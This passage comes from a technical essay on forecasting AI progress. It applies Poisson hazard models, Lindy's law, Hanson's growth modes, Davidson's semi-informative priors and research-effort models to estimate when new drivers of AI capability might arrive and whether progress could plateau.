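One choice is where to centre the next regime's growth rate. The approach of Pesaran and colleagues centres it on the average of all three regimes, 2.3 doublings a year, so the forecaster expects the next break to bring a slowdown. Koop and Potter's approach centres it on the latest regime's rate, 3.0, so the forecaster doesn't expect a slowdown. Over the two years after a break, the forecasts are 4.6 and 6 doublings. For AI, the latest regime seems the better guide, because developers keep the methods and computing power they have gained. But if part of the current pace is a temporary boost from moving compute to reinforcement learning, the long-run average deserves more weight.

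The other is the shape of the distribution. The normal distribution gives roughly a 5% chance that growth stops or reverses after the next break. A lognormal distribution, which is just as compatible with three positive growth rates, would make that chance zero. None of the three regimes was a plateau, so the data provide no direct evidence about how likely one is.

Longer records don't necessarily remove the problem. *Prior Elicitation in Multiple Change-Point Models* (Koop and Potter, 2004) reanalysed 112 years of coal-mining disasters, a standard example that Chib had also used. The evidence for at least one break was overwhelming, but the data favoured one break over two by a factor of only about 1.8. Under Chib's settings, requiring exactly one break put 76% of the prior probability on the last possible date. In forecasts averaged over the one-break and two-break models, Chib's prior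 gave more than a one in three chance of at least two disasters in the next year, while priors that treated the possible dates more evenly gave about one in five.

Koop and Potter's own model is also sensitive to its prior. In slides from 2006, they varied two settings of the prior for how long regimes last, and the estimated number of regimes in US output growth ranged from 12 to 78. Bauwens and colleagues, who used different priors, found no more than three breaks in any of their quarterly series. If half a century of quarterly data isn't enough to determine the number of regimes, eight years of data on AI models won't be enough either.

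A forecaster who considers a plateau possible should therefore include it explicitly, as a state with zero growth and a stated probability of starting. Suppose the fast trend has a 2% chance each quarter of stopping permanently. The expected gain over two years is then 5.5 doublings, almost exactly the same as in the example with fast and slow states, so the average forecasts barely distinguish the two models. But in that example the gain can't fall below 3.4 doublings, apart from noise, while here there is a 15% chance that progress stops within two years, possibly in the first quarter.

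## Estimating the wait for the next driver from past arrivals

In a regime-switching model of AI progress, the forecaster has to supply the chance of a switch, because one or two past changes are too few to determine it. To estimate when a new driver will arrive, a forecaster can at least start from how many have arrived before and over how many years.

### Hazard rates and Poisson arrivals

If the hazard rate (the chance per year of an event that hasn't happened yet) stays constant at λ, the chance that the event doesn't happen in the next s years is exp(−λs), and the average wait is 1/λ years.

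A Poisson process is a series of events that arrive at a constant hazard rate, λ. If drivers arrive once every five years on average, λ is 0.2 per year, and the chance of at least one in the next three years is 1 − exp(−0.6), or 45%. That chance is the same whether the last driver arrived yesterday or ten years ago. Ayres would have objected to the constant rate, since he thought breakthroughs depend on which barriers people have already passed.

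### When the rate is unknown

Nobody knows λ for drivers of AI progress. Laplace's rule of succession, the traditional way to estimate an unknown chance, puts the chance of success on the next trial at (S + 1)/(n + 2) after S successes in n trials. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) show that the rule fails for events that can happen at any moment, because its answer depends on how time is divided into trials. Suppose a region has had no earthquake for ten years. If the decade counts as one trial, the rule gives a 67% chance of another decade without one. If it counts as ten yearly trials, that chance is 52%.

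Sevilla and Erdil start instead from a prior for λ that is the same whether one measures time in months or years. The only prior with this property is proportional to 1/λ, which treats a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 as just as likely as one between 0.1 and 1. The probability of seeing k arrivals in T years is proportional to λ^k · exp(−λT). Multiplying by the prior gives λ^(k−1) · exp(−λT), and averaging exp(−λs) over that distribution gives

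P(no arrival in the next s years) = (T/(T + s))^k

The median wait is T(2^(1/k) − 1), and the mean wait is T/(k − 1).

The hazard rate implied by this formula is k/(T + s). It starts at the observed rate, k/T, and falls with each year without a new driver. λ itself stays constant, but each such year is evidence that it is low. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that uncertainty about the rate can produce this pattern even when the true hazard rate is rising.

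### Lindy's law

With k = 1, the chance of no arrival is T/(T + s), which falls to one half when s = T, a result known as Lindy's law. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula by assuming that he had come across something at a random point in its life. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years; it fell 20 years later.

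Caves (2000) points out in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that Gott's rule, used in place of ordinary knowledge about lifespans, gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a one in three chance of living past 150. Caves also notes that learning something's age, by itself, only rules out shorter lifetimes. Lindy's law needs a further assumption, such as Gott's assumption that the observer arrives at a random time, which makes the age informative about the rate. People who write about AI paradigms because a breakthrough has just happened haven't arrived at a random time.

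For k = 1 the mean wait is infinite, although Lindy's law is often stated as an average. *The Lindy effect* (2012), a post on John D. Cook's blog, models lifetimes with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of surviving past time t falls as 1/t^c and the mean exists only if c is greater than 1. Lindy's law with c = 1 is therefore a statement about the median. For the mean remaining life to equal the present age, c must be 2, which raises the chance that a seven-year-old AI trend ends within two years from 22% to 40%.

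### Counting landmarks

In May 2026, Scott Alexander listed the main discoveries leading to today's large language models (LLMs) in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*:

- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, an early network with several layers
- 2010: modern deep learning
- 2017: the transformer, the network design behind LLMs
- 2022: chatbots, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers
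- 2024: chain of thought, the step-by-step working that reasoning models produce

Alexander was answering people who say that human-level AI needs a new paradigm and is therefore far away. Applying Lindy's law, he gave even odds of an advance as big as the transformer within nine years, and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, he gave even odds within 16 years and a 25% chance within five.

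The same list supports quite different estimates:

| What the forecaster counts | k | T, years | Chance of another within three years | Median wait, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, RLHF and chain of thought, since 2010 | 3 | 16 | 40% | 4.2 |
| The same without RLHF | 2 | 16 | 29% | 6.6 |
| Time since the transformer | 1 | 9 | 25% | 9 |
| Time since deep learning | 1 | 16 | 16% | 16 |
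| Time since chain of thought | 1 | 2 | 60% | 2 |
| Everything after 1967 | 4 | 59 | 18% | 11 |

Some of this spread is legitimate because the rows describe advances of different sizes, and one as big as deep learning should be rarer than one as big as chain of thought. But the first two rows differ only in whether RLHF counts as a driver or mainly as a way to make existing models easier to use, and people could argue about that indefinitely.

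A less obvious choice in the first row is to leave out deep learning, the arrival that begins its 16 years. Lindy's law does count the arrival that begins its period. Counting deep learning too makes k equal to 4 and raises the three-year chance from 40% to 50%. Sevilla and Erdil's general recommendation includes this extra arrival, but their worked example on Chilean earthquakes leaves it out. With three earthquakes in 12 years, the chance of none in the next 7.5 years is 38% without the extra arrival and 23% with it.

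Even if everyone agreed on the count, three arrivals would be too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 90% range for λ in the first row runs from one arrival every 20 years to one every two and a half years.

Hindsight is a more serious problem. Alexander describes his list as an evolutionary tree, so it contains only the ancestors of current LLMs. It leaves out expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules that many companies adopted in the 1980s before they faded. A forecaster in 1985 would probably have counted them. The omission also makes recent arrivals look more frequent. If the four landmarks after 1967 had arrived at a constant rate, the chance of all four falling in the last 16 of the 59 years would be about 0.5%. The rate may really have risen, since the field now has far more researchers, but a list of ancestors would tend to show this pattern even if it hadn't.

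Drivers also take time to recognize, so the last year or two of the record may contain one that nobody has identified yet. A forecaster in 2026 may undercount recent drivers and also leave out old ones that led nowhere.

### Slowing, invention and effect

Three dates matter when one driver replaces another: when the current driver slows, when someone invents its successor, and when the successor starts to affect the trend. These dates can be years apart. Alexander notes, for example, that ChatGPT came five years after the transformer.

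His list dates the transformer by its invention but the other two recent entries by their wide use. Researchers had published RLHF by 2017 and chain-of-thought prompting by early 2022. Using those dates still leaves three arrivals since 2010, so the first row's estimate stays at 40%, but it now applies to another invention rather than another visible effect. Lindy's law is more sensitive to the change because it uses only the latest date. Moving the last arrival from 2024 to 2022 lowers the three-year chance it gives from 60% to 43%.

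Suppose a successor takes two years to have an effect after it is invented. If nothing suitable exists yet, the chance of an effect within three years is only 17%, because the invention must come within one. However, delaying every event in a Poisson process by two years produces another Poisson process with the same rate. If as many inventions as usual are already in development, the chance of an effect within three years is therefore still 40%. Adding a delay to the forecast is right only if unusually few are in development.

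Alexander thinks there are plenty of ideas for new paradigms, but that laboratories won't risk one while LLMs still improve with scale. If scaling stops producing gains, he expects them to spend a few months trying proposals "that they already have lying around", and then progress to resume. He also expects the delay after an invention to be shorter than the transformer's five years, because most of that time went into building up computing power that now exists.

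It is plausible that new drivers arrive on demand, when the current one stalls, but that would contradict the Poisson assumption. The hazard rate would be low while the current driver works and very high once it stalls, so an average over 16 years would describe neither situation. Evidence about on-demand arrivals would have to come from past stalls, and those are not very encouraging. Alexander's list has a gap of about 43 years before deep learning, during which enthusiasm and funding for AI collapsed more than once. Airspeed records stalled too, and no new driver has arrived since.

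### Two uses of Lindy's law

Astral Codex Ten had already applied Lindy's law to the trend and estimated a 22% chance that AI scaling would end within two years. The nine-year estimate is instead for the arrival of a new driver. The two are connected because the trend ends if the current driver stops producing gains before the next one is ready.

Let a be the current driver's age in years, and apply Lindy's law both to how long it lasts and to the wait for a successor as big as the transformer. If the two are independent, the chance of a break within two years is

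∫₀² a/(a + x)² · 9/(9 + x) dx

The first factor is the probability density that the driver runs out after x years, and the second is the chance that no successor has arrived by then.

If the driver is LLM scaling as a whole, which is seven years old, the two-year estimate is 20%, close to Alexander's 22%, so his two uses of Lindy's law are consistent over that period. Over seven years they differ somewhat, with a 39% chance of a break before a successor arrives and a 50% chance, under Lindy's law, that the trend ends.

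But the landmark list counts chain of thought separately. If the driver is reasoning training, which is two years old, the chance of a break within two years is 46%. The faster arrival rate, based on three landmarks in 16 years, lowers it only to 44%. Reasoning training has a 50% chance of running out in that time, so a 22% chance of a break would require a successor to be ready in more than half of those cases. The arrival estimates imply a successor would be ready in about one in ten.

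A forecaster therefore can't treat reasoning training as a short-lived driver, assume that successors arrive at random, and still keep the 22%. Either the older scaling of LLMs can sustain the trend alone, or successors arrive when developers need them, or the trend is more likely to break than its age suggests.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson used past arrivals to forecast a much larger change. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, divided two million years of world economic output into periods of exponential growth, or modes. His preferred model combines three of them:

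| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 |

(Industry becomes dominant so late because the model treats its takeover from farming as very gradual.)

Hanson measured the length of each mode in doublings of output rather than years. Hunting lasted nearly two million years and farming less than seven thousand, but each produced about eight doublings. He then assumed that past modes are a fair sample of future ones, and used the growth of animal brains, his reference for the period before humans, as an extra case. Each new mode had grown about 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before, so on that assumption the next would double the economy every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

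The dates were much less consistent. If industry produced as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Using the number of doublings from brain growth gave 2072. Counting each mode's own doublings while it was dominant, instead of the increase in total output, gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. Another model, a simple sum of four exponentials, gave dates from 1963 to 2162.

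Hanson's summaries changed too. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 email, he suggested a new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In the final abstract, he wrote that the evidence "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with output doubling in days. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later forecast in which Hanson names AI as the most likely cause.

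Hanson also tested the models on data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the following century, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred model predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry in about 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing were less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

Later data support the same conclusion. The preferred model implies that world output should have doubled about every 13 years between 2000 and 2019, but it took the whole 19 years to double once, according to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

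The obvious objection, which Holtz raises in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, is that the supposed series rests on only two transitions in all of human history. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow a regular pattern, though he considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do.

Measured in doublings of the economy instead of years, there have been two completed modes in about 27 doublings. If the economy doubles every 20 years, the next century will contain five more, and the unknown-rate formula gives a 1 − (27/32)², or 29%, chance of a new mode in that time. Hanson found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. He was confident because he assumed that modes last a similar number of doublings, which would mean the industrial mode is nearly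 due to end or overdue. In a Poisson process, a long wait doesn't make the next arrival more likely. Two completed modes of similar length are too little evidence to tell which assumption is right.

Roodman's alternative model has no separate modes. Output y grows according to dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), plus random shocks. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, because more people and resources produce more ideas. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Most historical observations fall near the middle of the model's predicted ranges.

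In this model, output reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047. Roodman treats this result as a sign of instability rather than a forecast. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used an earlier model of the same kind to predict an infinite world population on 13 November 2026. Roodman's model is also a poor fit for the past two centuries, when American output per person grew at a nearly constant rate.

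If growth accelerated continuously, the farming and industrial revolutions were small deviations from a smooth trend, and there were no separate arrivals to count. AI's landmarks could likewise be the most memorable improvements in a steadier series. The wait for the next landmark would then depend mostly on how large an improvement has to be before people name it.

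## Letting research effort change the arrival rate

A constant hazard rate treats every year alike, although far more people and computers work on AI now than in 1990. If new drivers come out of research, the hazard rate should depend on how much research there is:

λ(t) = λ₀ · R(t)^θ · D(t)

Here λ₀ is today's hazard rate, and R is research input, such as researchers or compute for experiments, as a multiple of today's level. The exponent θ sets the returns to extra research. Doubling research doubles the hazard rate when θ = 1, but raises it by only 41% when θ = 0.5, perhaps because many teams try the same things. The difficulty term D starts at 1 and falls as new drivers get harder to find.

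### Growing effort

Suppose R grows at a constant rate g, so that R(t) = exp(gt), while D stays at 1. The hazard rate is then λ₀ · exp(θgt), and adding it up over the next s years gives

Λ = λ₀ · (exp(θgs) − 1)/(θg)

The chance of at least one arrival in that time is 1 − exp(−Λ). If λ₀ is 0.19 a year, the average for three arrivals in 16 years, and research input doesn't grow, the chance of a new driver within three years is 43%. If research input grows 30% a year, continuously compounded, and θ is 0.5, Λ rises from 0.57 to 0.72 and the chance to 51%.

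However, 0.19 is an average over 16 years in which research effort was also growing. If it grew at the same pace throughout, those years contained only as much effective research as 6.1 years at today's level. Three arrivals in 6.1 years imply a current hazard rate of 0.49, which raises the three-year chance to 85%, or 77% after allowing for uncertainty about the rate. A forecaster who accounts for research growth in the future but not in the past will therefore greatly underestimate the chance.

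The dates of past arrivals are weak evidence on whether the rate has been rising. The landmarks in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* fall in 2017, 2022 and 2024, which favours this rising rate over a constant one by a factor of 1.9. If the forecaster instead uses the years when researchers first published the ideas (2017, 2017 and 2022), the dates favour the constant rate by a factor of 1.5.

### Which input to count

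The best-known estimate of growth in AI research is in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report on when human-level AI might arrive. Davidson used the number of peer-reviewed AI papers, which had grown about 11% a year over the two decades to 2019. Estimates from other sources ranged from 3% to 21%. These figures are old, and paper counts are a poor measure of research at companies that keep much of their work secret.

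Compute is growing far faster, judging by Epoch AI's figures for spending at OpenAI and Anthropic, though that money also pays for serving customers and for large training runs. The table gives the chance of a new driver within three years if the hazard rate starts at 0.19 and difficulty doesn't change.

| Research input | Growth per year | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 11% | 46% | 44% |
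| OpenAI's compute spending | Threefold | 77% | 49% |
| Anthropic's compute spending | Fourfold | 85% | 51% |

The lower value of θ is probably more accurate for compute. Davidson treated 5% more compute as worth about as much as 1% more research. He based this on OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for one image-recognition result 44-fold in seven years. Compute efficiency therefore doubled about 5.5 times while cumulative research doubled roughly once. If θ is 0.5 for researchers, it is about 0.1 for compute, and even a fourfold yearly increase in compute has about the same effect as the 30% growth in the first example.

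### Rising difficulty

If D falls at a constant rate d, the hazard rate becomes λ₀ · exp((θg − d)t). If difficulty grows as fast as effective effort, so that d = θg, the hazard rate is constant again. If difficulty grows faster, the hazard rate falls toward zero. With θg at 0.15 and d at 0.25, Λ can never exceed 0.19/0.10, or 1.9. The chance that no further driver ever arrives is then 15%, compared with zero under a constant hazard rate.

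In 1992 the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published a model of economic growth in which innovations arrive by a Poisson process whose rate depends on the number of people doing research. Each innovation raises productivity by the same factor. Innovations never get harder to find, so a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever.

The evidence is against that assumption. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divided growth rates by the research effort behind them. Research effort in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth had not risen with it, so the growth produced by a given amount of research halved about every 13 years. They found that research productivity had also declined in nearly every case they examined, including crop yields, medicine and more than 85% of the firms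 in their sample. By the time of the study, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Chips make a good test because Burg and Ausubel divided much of the same history into waves. The midpoints of their six waves are 6, 8, 11, 8 and 9 years apart. An 18-fold increase in researchers didn't shorten the time between waves, so rising difficulty seems to have offset the entire increase.

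In a stacked S-curve model, progress could get harder within each driver while finding the next driver gets no harder. Bloom and colleagues considered this possibility for the whole economy, with steam power, electricity and semiconductors as successive product lines. In the extreme case where all growth comes from new lines, the national figures measure how hard those lines are to find, and research productivity still fell sharply. They acknowledged that the productivity of the search for new lines could have stayed constant if all the extra researchers went into improving existing products. They considered this unlikely for an economy with a growing population, but it is more plausible for AI, where most laboratories may be scaling up methods that already work.

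Difficulty may also rise with each discovery instead of with time. Suppose each new driver multiplies D by exp(−b). The hazard rate grows between arrivals and drops at each one, and over a long period the average number of arrivals per year settles at

θg/b

This has the same form as Bloom and colleagues' formula for long-run growth, in which the growth rate of technology equals the growth rate of research divided by a measure of diminishing returns. If each driver makes the next one twice as hard to find, b is ln(2), or 0.69. With θg at 0.15, drivers arrive every 4.6 years on average. If growth in research fell from 30% to 4.3% a year, the average for American research since the 1930s, the average wait would rise to 32 years.

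In the long run, then, the frequency of new drivers depends on how fast research grows rather than on how much of it there is. Arrivals may therefore become less frequent once companies can no longer triple their compute budgets every year. Alexander thinks that growth in the number of researchers usually offsets the rising difficulty of ideas, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. He expects the AI field to do better because its workforce has grown unusually fast and AI systems will soon add to it.

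### Semi-informative priors

Davidson developed a way to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) using little more than the amount of research that has so far failed to produce it. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. The method divides research into trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that the next trial succeeds after N failures is 1/(N + 2). If a trial is a year and AI research began in 1956, this implies that the field's founders had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten.

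Davidson replaced the 2 with a number m chosen from outside evidence:

P(next trial succeeds) = 1/(N + m)

The first-trial probability, 1/m, is the chance of AGI in the first year of research, before any failures. If it is 1/100, then after 64 failed years the chance for 2021 is 1/164. Compounding the yearly chances from 2021 gives a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule.

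Davidson chose m by comparing AGI with other kinds of achievement (*Report on Semi-Informative Priors*). Scientific fields sometimes reach very ambitious goals within a few decades, which is evidence against a first-trial probability below 1/1,000. Technologies that transform work and society are very rare (Davidson counted the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions), which is evidence against one above 1/100. Davidson's central choice was 1/300. Davidson describes all these judgements as highly subjective, and the first-trial probability affects the answer more than any other input.

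A trial can also be a fixed percentage increase in research or compute. Research fields typically grow about 4% a year, so Davidson counted 4% growth in AI research as one trial, equivalent to a year in a typical field. At 11% annual growth, there are nearly three trials a year. For compute, a 20% increase counts as one trial.

| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
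| Increase in research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Increase in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The figures are chances of AGI by 2036. Changing the definition nearly quadruples the central estimate, mostly because research and compute were growing faster than in a typical field. Part of the increase for compute comes from Davidson giving half the weight to a late starting date, around when enough computing power to match a human brain became affordable, which excludes many of the earlier failures. Davidson combined the three definitions, allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and reached an overall estimate of 8%.

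Counting percentage increases in total research means assuming that progress gets harder as research accumulates. The hazard rate is proportional to R/C, where C is all the research done so far, so each new researcher adds less to the hazard rate as C grows. When R grows exponentially, C grows at the same rate and the hazard rate is constant. A sudden doubling of R doubles the hazard rate at first, but the increase then fades. If research grows 30% a year before and after the doubling, the hazard rate is only about a quarter above its old level three years later.

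Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains a further setting, the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failure changes the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100. With one virtual success, a hundred failures cut the chance for the next trial to 1/200. With ten virtual successes, the same failures cut it only to 1/110, because the forecaster was surer of the difficulty at the start. Davidson mostly used one. (The commentary gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but that is the chance of AGI by 2036 with calendar-year trials.)

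### From AGI to the next driver

Drivers, unlike AGI, have arrived before, so a forecaster can use successes as well as failures. After k successes in N trials, the chance of success on the next trial is (k + 1)/(N + m), where 1/m is the first-trial probability. With three arrivals in 16 years and a first-trial probability of 1/5, the chance for the next year is 4/21, or 19%, and the chance of another driver within three years is 45%. Three successes are not many, so the first-trial probability still matters a good deal, and lowering it to 1/20 reduces the three-year chance to 29%.

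Davidson's adjustment for fast-growing inputs is mostly unnecessary here, though. Davidson took the first-trial probability from other fields, so AI's faster growth was a reason to raise it. The record of past drivers comes from AI itself and already reflects that growth, so raising the estimate again would count the growth twice. The estimate needs adjusting only if the input will grow faster or slower than it did during the record. If the unknown-rate formula gives a 40% chance over three years at the old pace, doubling the input's growth rate raises it to 62%, and halving the growth rate lowers it to 24%.

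One weakness Davidson lists is that the method uses no evidence about how close researchers are to the goal. This may matter even more for drivers, because a new training method could be working in a laboratory today without anyone outside knowing, whereas AGI was clearly not about to arrive in 2021. Davidson also concedes that research isn't a series of independent trials, but found that a model with several steps to complete in order gave hazard rates within a factor of two after a few decades. This result supports using the method for a forecast to 2100 more than for a three-year forecast.

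### Effort that waits for a slowdown

So far, the model has held research on new drivers at a fixed share of all AI research. If Alexander is right that laboratories will try new paradigms only once scaling stalls, the share depends on whether the current driver has stalled. Suppose it is 5% now and would jump to 50% in a stall. With θ = 0.5, ten times the effort raises the hazard rate by a factor of √10, from 0.19 to 0.60 a year, and shortens the average wait from just over five years to about 20 months. Alexander expects a delay of only a few months. Even an average wait of six months would require a hazard rate of 2 a year and therefore about 110 times the effort, an increase that is possible only if the share starts below 1%.

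Alexander's forecast therefore requires ideas that are nearly ready and lack only compute, as well as extra effort. Suppose there are 20 such proposals, each with a 5% chance of working, and the laboratories can test all of them within months. If the chances are independent, at least one works 64% of the time. In the other 36% of cases, all of them fail and the field has to wait for a new idea, probably for years. The chance that all of them fail is higher if the proposals share a weakness, which is quite likely when they come from the same research community. A forecaster who accepts Alexander's account should give separate probabilities to at least one proposal working and to all of them failing.

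A stall could also reduce the total amount of research. Investors pay for compute because they expect progress, and funding collapsed after earlier disappointments in AI. If total research halved while the share devoted to new drivers rose tenfold, research on new drivers would rise only fivefold and the average wait would be about 28 months.

### When AI does the research

AI systems can themselves increase research input, and two recent assessments of how much they do so seem to conflict.

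The more dramatic example is from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, even the group member who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

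*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a narrower test by Epoch AI, in which AI agents had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but the best result, from GPT-5.6 Sol, was 15% of the human technique's gain. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

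The results are compatible because much of AI research is engineering. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks done at a frontier laboratory and rates how far current AI automates each one. If AI did half the work ten times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research overall would go 1.8 times as fast, even if people still came up with all the new ideas.

Other evidence fits that division. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, *An apple picking model for AI R&D* credits humans with the deep improvements, such as the Muon training method, which cut training time by 21%. Four recent improvements are tagged as AI-assisted. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who knew the questions best rejected both results.

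Epoch AI's test covers a single technique and sets a high bar, because published methods are the ones that worked and most human projects with the same budget would probably fall short of them too. But a driver such as reasoning training is a much bigger advance than the technique in the test, so the result is still a reason not to apply the full 1.7-fold speed-up to the arrival of new drivers. The right multiplier for the hazard rate is probably more than 1, because AI helps people test their own ideas sooner. If it is between 1 and 1.7, the chance of a new driver arriving within three years is between 43% and 62%.

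Faster engineering also uses up the current driver sooner. If the driver runs out at a constant hazard rate μ and a successor arrives at a constant rate λ, the chance that the driver runs out first is μ/(μ + λ). With both rates at 0.19, that chance is 50%. If AI makes the driver run out 1.7 times as fast but doesn't help find its successor, the chance rises to 63%. AI could therefore speed up progress now and still make a plateau more likely.

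The speed-up may also grow. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the automation of coding by extrapolating the gain that software engineers get from AI. It estimates how long this gain, measured as the speed-up minus one, takes to double. If a 1.7-fold speed-up applied fully to the search for new drivers and its gain of 0.7 doubled every year, the three-year chance of a new driver would be 85%, compared with 62% if the speed-up stayed at 1.7. The update, published in August, reported that the group's forecasts had changed little and were somewhat more secure. Less than three months later, METR's estimate led the group to shorten them sharply, so any figure for this feedback is likely to change quickly.

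## Combining the parts into one forecast

The remaining gain from the current driver, the wait for the next one and the size of that next driver are all uncertain. A forecaster can combine their ranges by simulation, since simply adding them together doesn't work. The forecaster draws one value from each range, works out the future that follows, and repeats this thousands of times.

### The simulation, step by step

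Let x be the natural log of capability, for instance of the time horizon. One unit of x multiplies capability by 2.7, and 0.69 units is one doubling. Gains in x add up, as in a log sum. Each run has six steps:

1. Draw the arrival rate λ, and any other constant that the forecaster is unsure of.
2. Draw the current driver's remaining gain and how long it will take to deliver it.
3. Draw the wait until the next driver starts to affect the trend.
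4. Draw that driver's total gain and its speed.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until an arrival falls after the forecast date.
6. For every month up to that date, add what each driver has delivered so far to today's x.

If arrivals have a constant hazard rate, the wait in step 3 is −ln(u)/λ, where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.5 a year and the forecast covers four years. In one run, the current driver can still add 2.0 to x. The first draw is u = 0.52, so the next driver arrives after 1.3 years, and it can add 3.4. The second draw is u = 0.21, which gives a further wait of 3.1 years, so the following driver arrives after the forecast date. If the first two drivers deliver their full gains by that date, x rises by 5.4 and capability grows about 220-fold.

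After 10,000 runs, the forecaster sorts the results for each date from lowest to highest. The 5,000th is the median and the 1,000th is the 10th percentile. The chance of a plateau is the share of runs that meet a definition chosen beforehand, such as less than one doubling in two years. With 10,000 runs, a 10% chance has a sampling error of only 0.3 percentage points, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the ranges the forecaster put in.

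### Why the average is a straight line

Suppose the waits are independent draws from one distribution and the gains are independent draws from another. The average growth rate is then

(total gain / number of drivers) × (number of drivers / time)

As time passes, the first ratio approaches the mean gain and the second approaches one divided by the mean wait. Log capability therefore grows at a long-run rate of

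mean gain / mean wait

Probability theorists call this the renewal-reward theorem. *Renewal Processes with Costs and Rewards* (Vlasiou, 2014) explains that it also holds when a gain depends on the wait before it, as a taxi fare depends on the length of the trip. Under mild extra conditions, it still holds when the gain builds up gradually.

If drivers arrive at a constant hazard rate λ and deliver their full gains immediately, the average forecast for x is a straight line from the first day. The expected number of arrivals in t years is λt, so the expected rise in x is λt times the mean gain. A straight line in x is a single exponential. So the stacked model's average forecast matches an exponential with the same long-run slope, however many drivers it has, as long as they arrive at random and nobody has specific information about the next one.

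*A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (Aghion and Howitt, 1990) reached a similar result for a whole economy. In its balanced-growth case, the log of output follows a random walk with drift, and the drift depends on how large and how likely innovations are. Ge and colleagues similarly interpret METR's exponential as a prediction that new breakthroughs will keep sustaining the trend.

Forecasters can also use the formula to check their inputs. If drivers arrive at 0.19 a year, the average for three landmarks in 16 years, and each brings a gain of 3, log capability grows by 0.57 a year. Capability then doubles in nearly 15 months, while time horizons have doubled about every seven months or faster since 2019. A simulation with these inputs would forecast a sharp slowdown only because they don't match past growth. The forecaster should change the rate or the gains until they do, or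 give a reason why future growth will be slower.

### How wide the spread is

For constant-rate arrivals with sudden gains that have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the variance of the total gain is

λt(μ² + σ²)

Suppose an average of 0.5 drivers arrive each year, and each adds a gain with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, in natural-log units. Over four years, the expected number of arrivals is 2 and the expected total gain is 6, or about 400-fold growth. The variance of the total gain is 2 × (9 + 1) = 20, so its standard deviation is about 4.5. The chance that no driver arrives is exp(−2), or 13.5%.

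Uncertainty about how many drivers will arrive accounts for 18 of the forecast's variance of 20, and uncertainty about their sizes accounts for the other 2, so better estimates of size would barely narrow the forecast.

The average rise of 6 is compatible with very different spreads:

| Drivers per year | Gain of each | Mean over four years | Standard deviation | Chance of no arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
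| 1 | 1.5 ± 0.5 | 6 | 3.2 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 3 ± 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 13.5% |
| 0.25 | 6 ± 2 | 6 | 6.3 | 37% |

All three rows have the same slope, so a trend line fitted to the past can't show which one is right. The choice depends on what the forecaster counts as a driver. Splitting each past driver into two halves moves the forecast up one row and nearly eliminates the chance of a long gap. That would be a mistake if the halves came from the same discovery, because they would tend to arrive together instead of independently.

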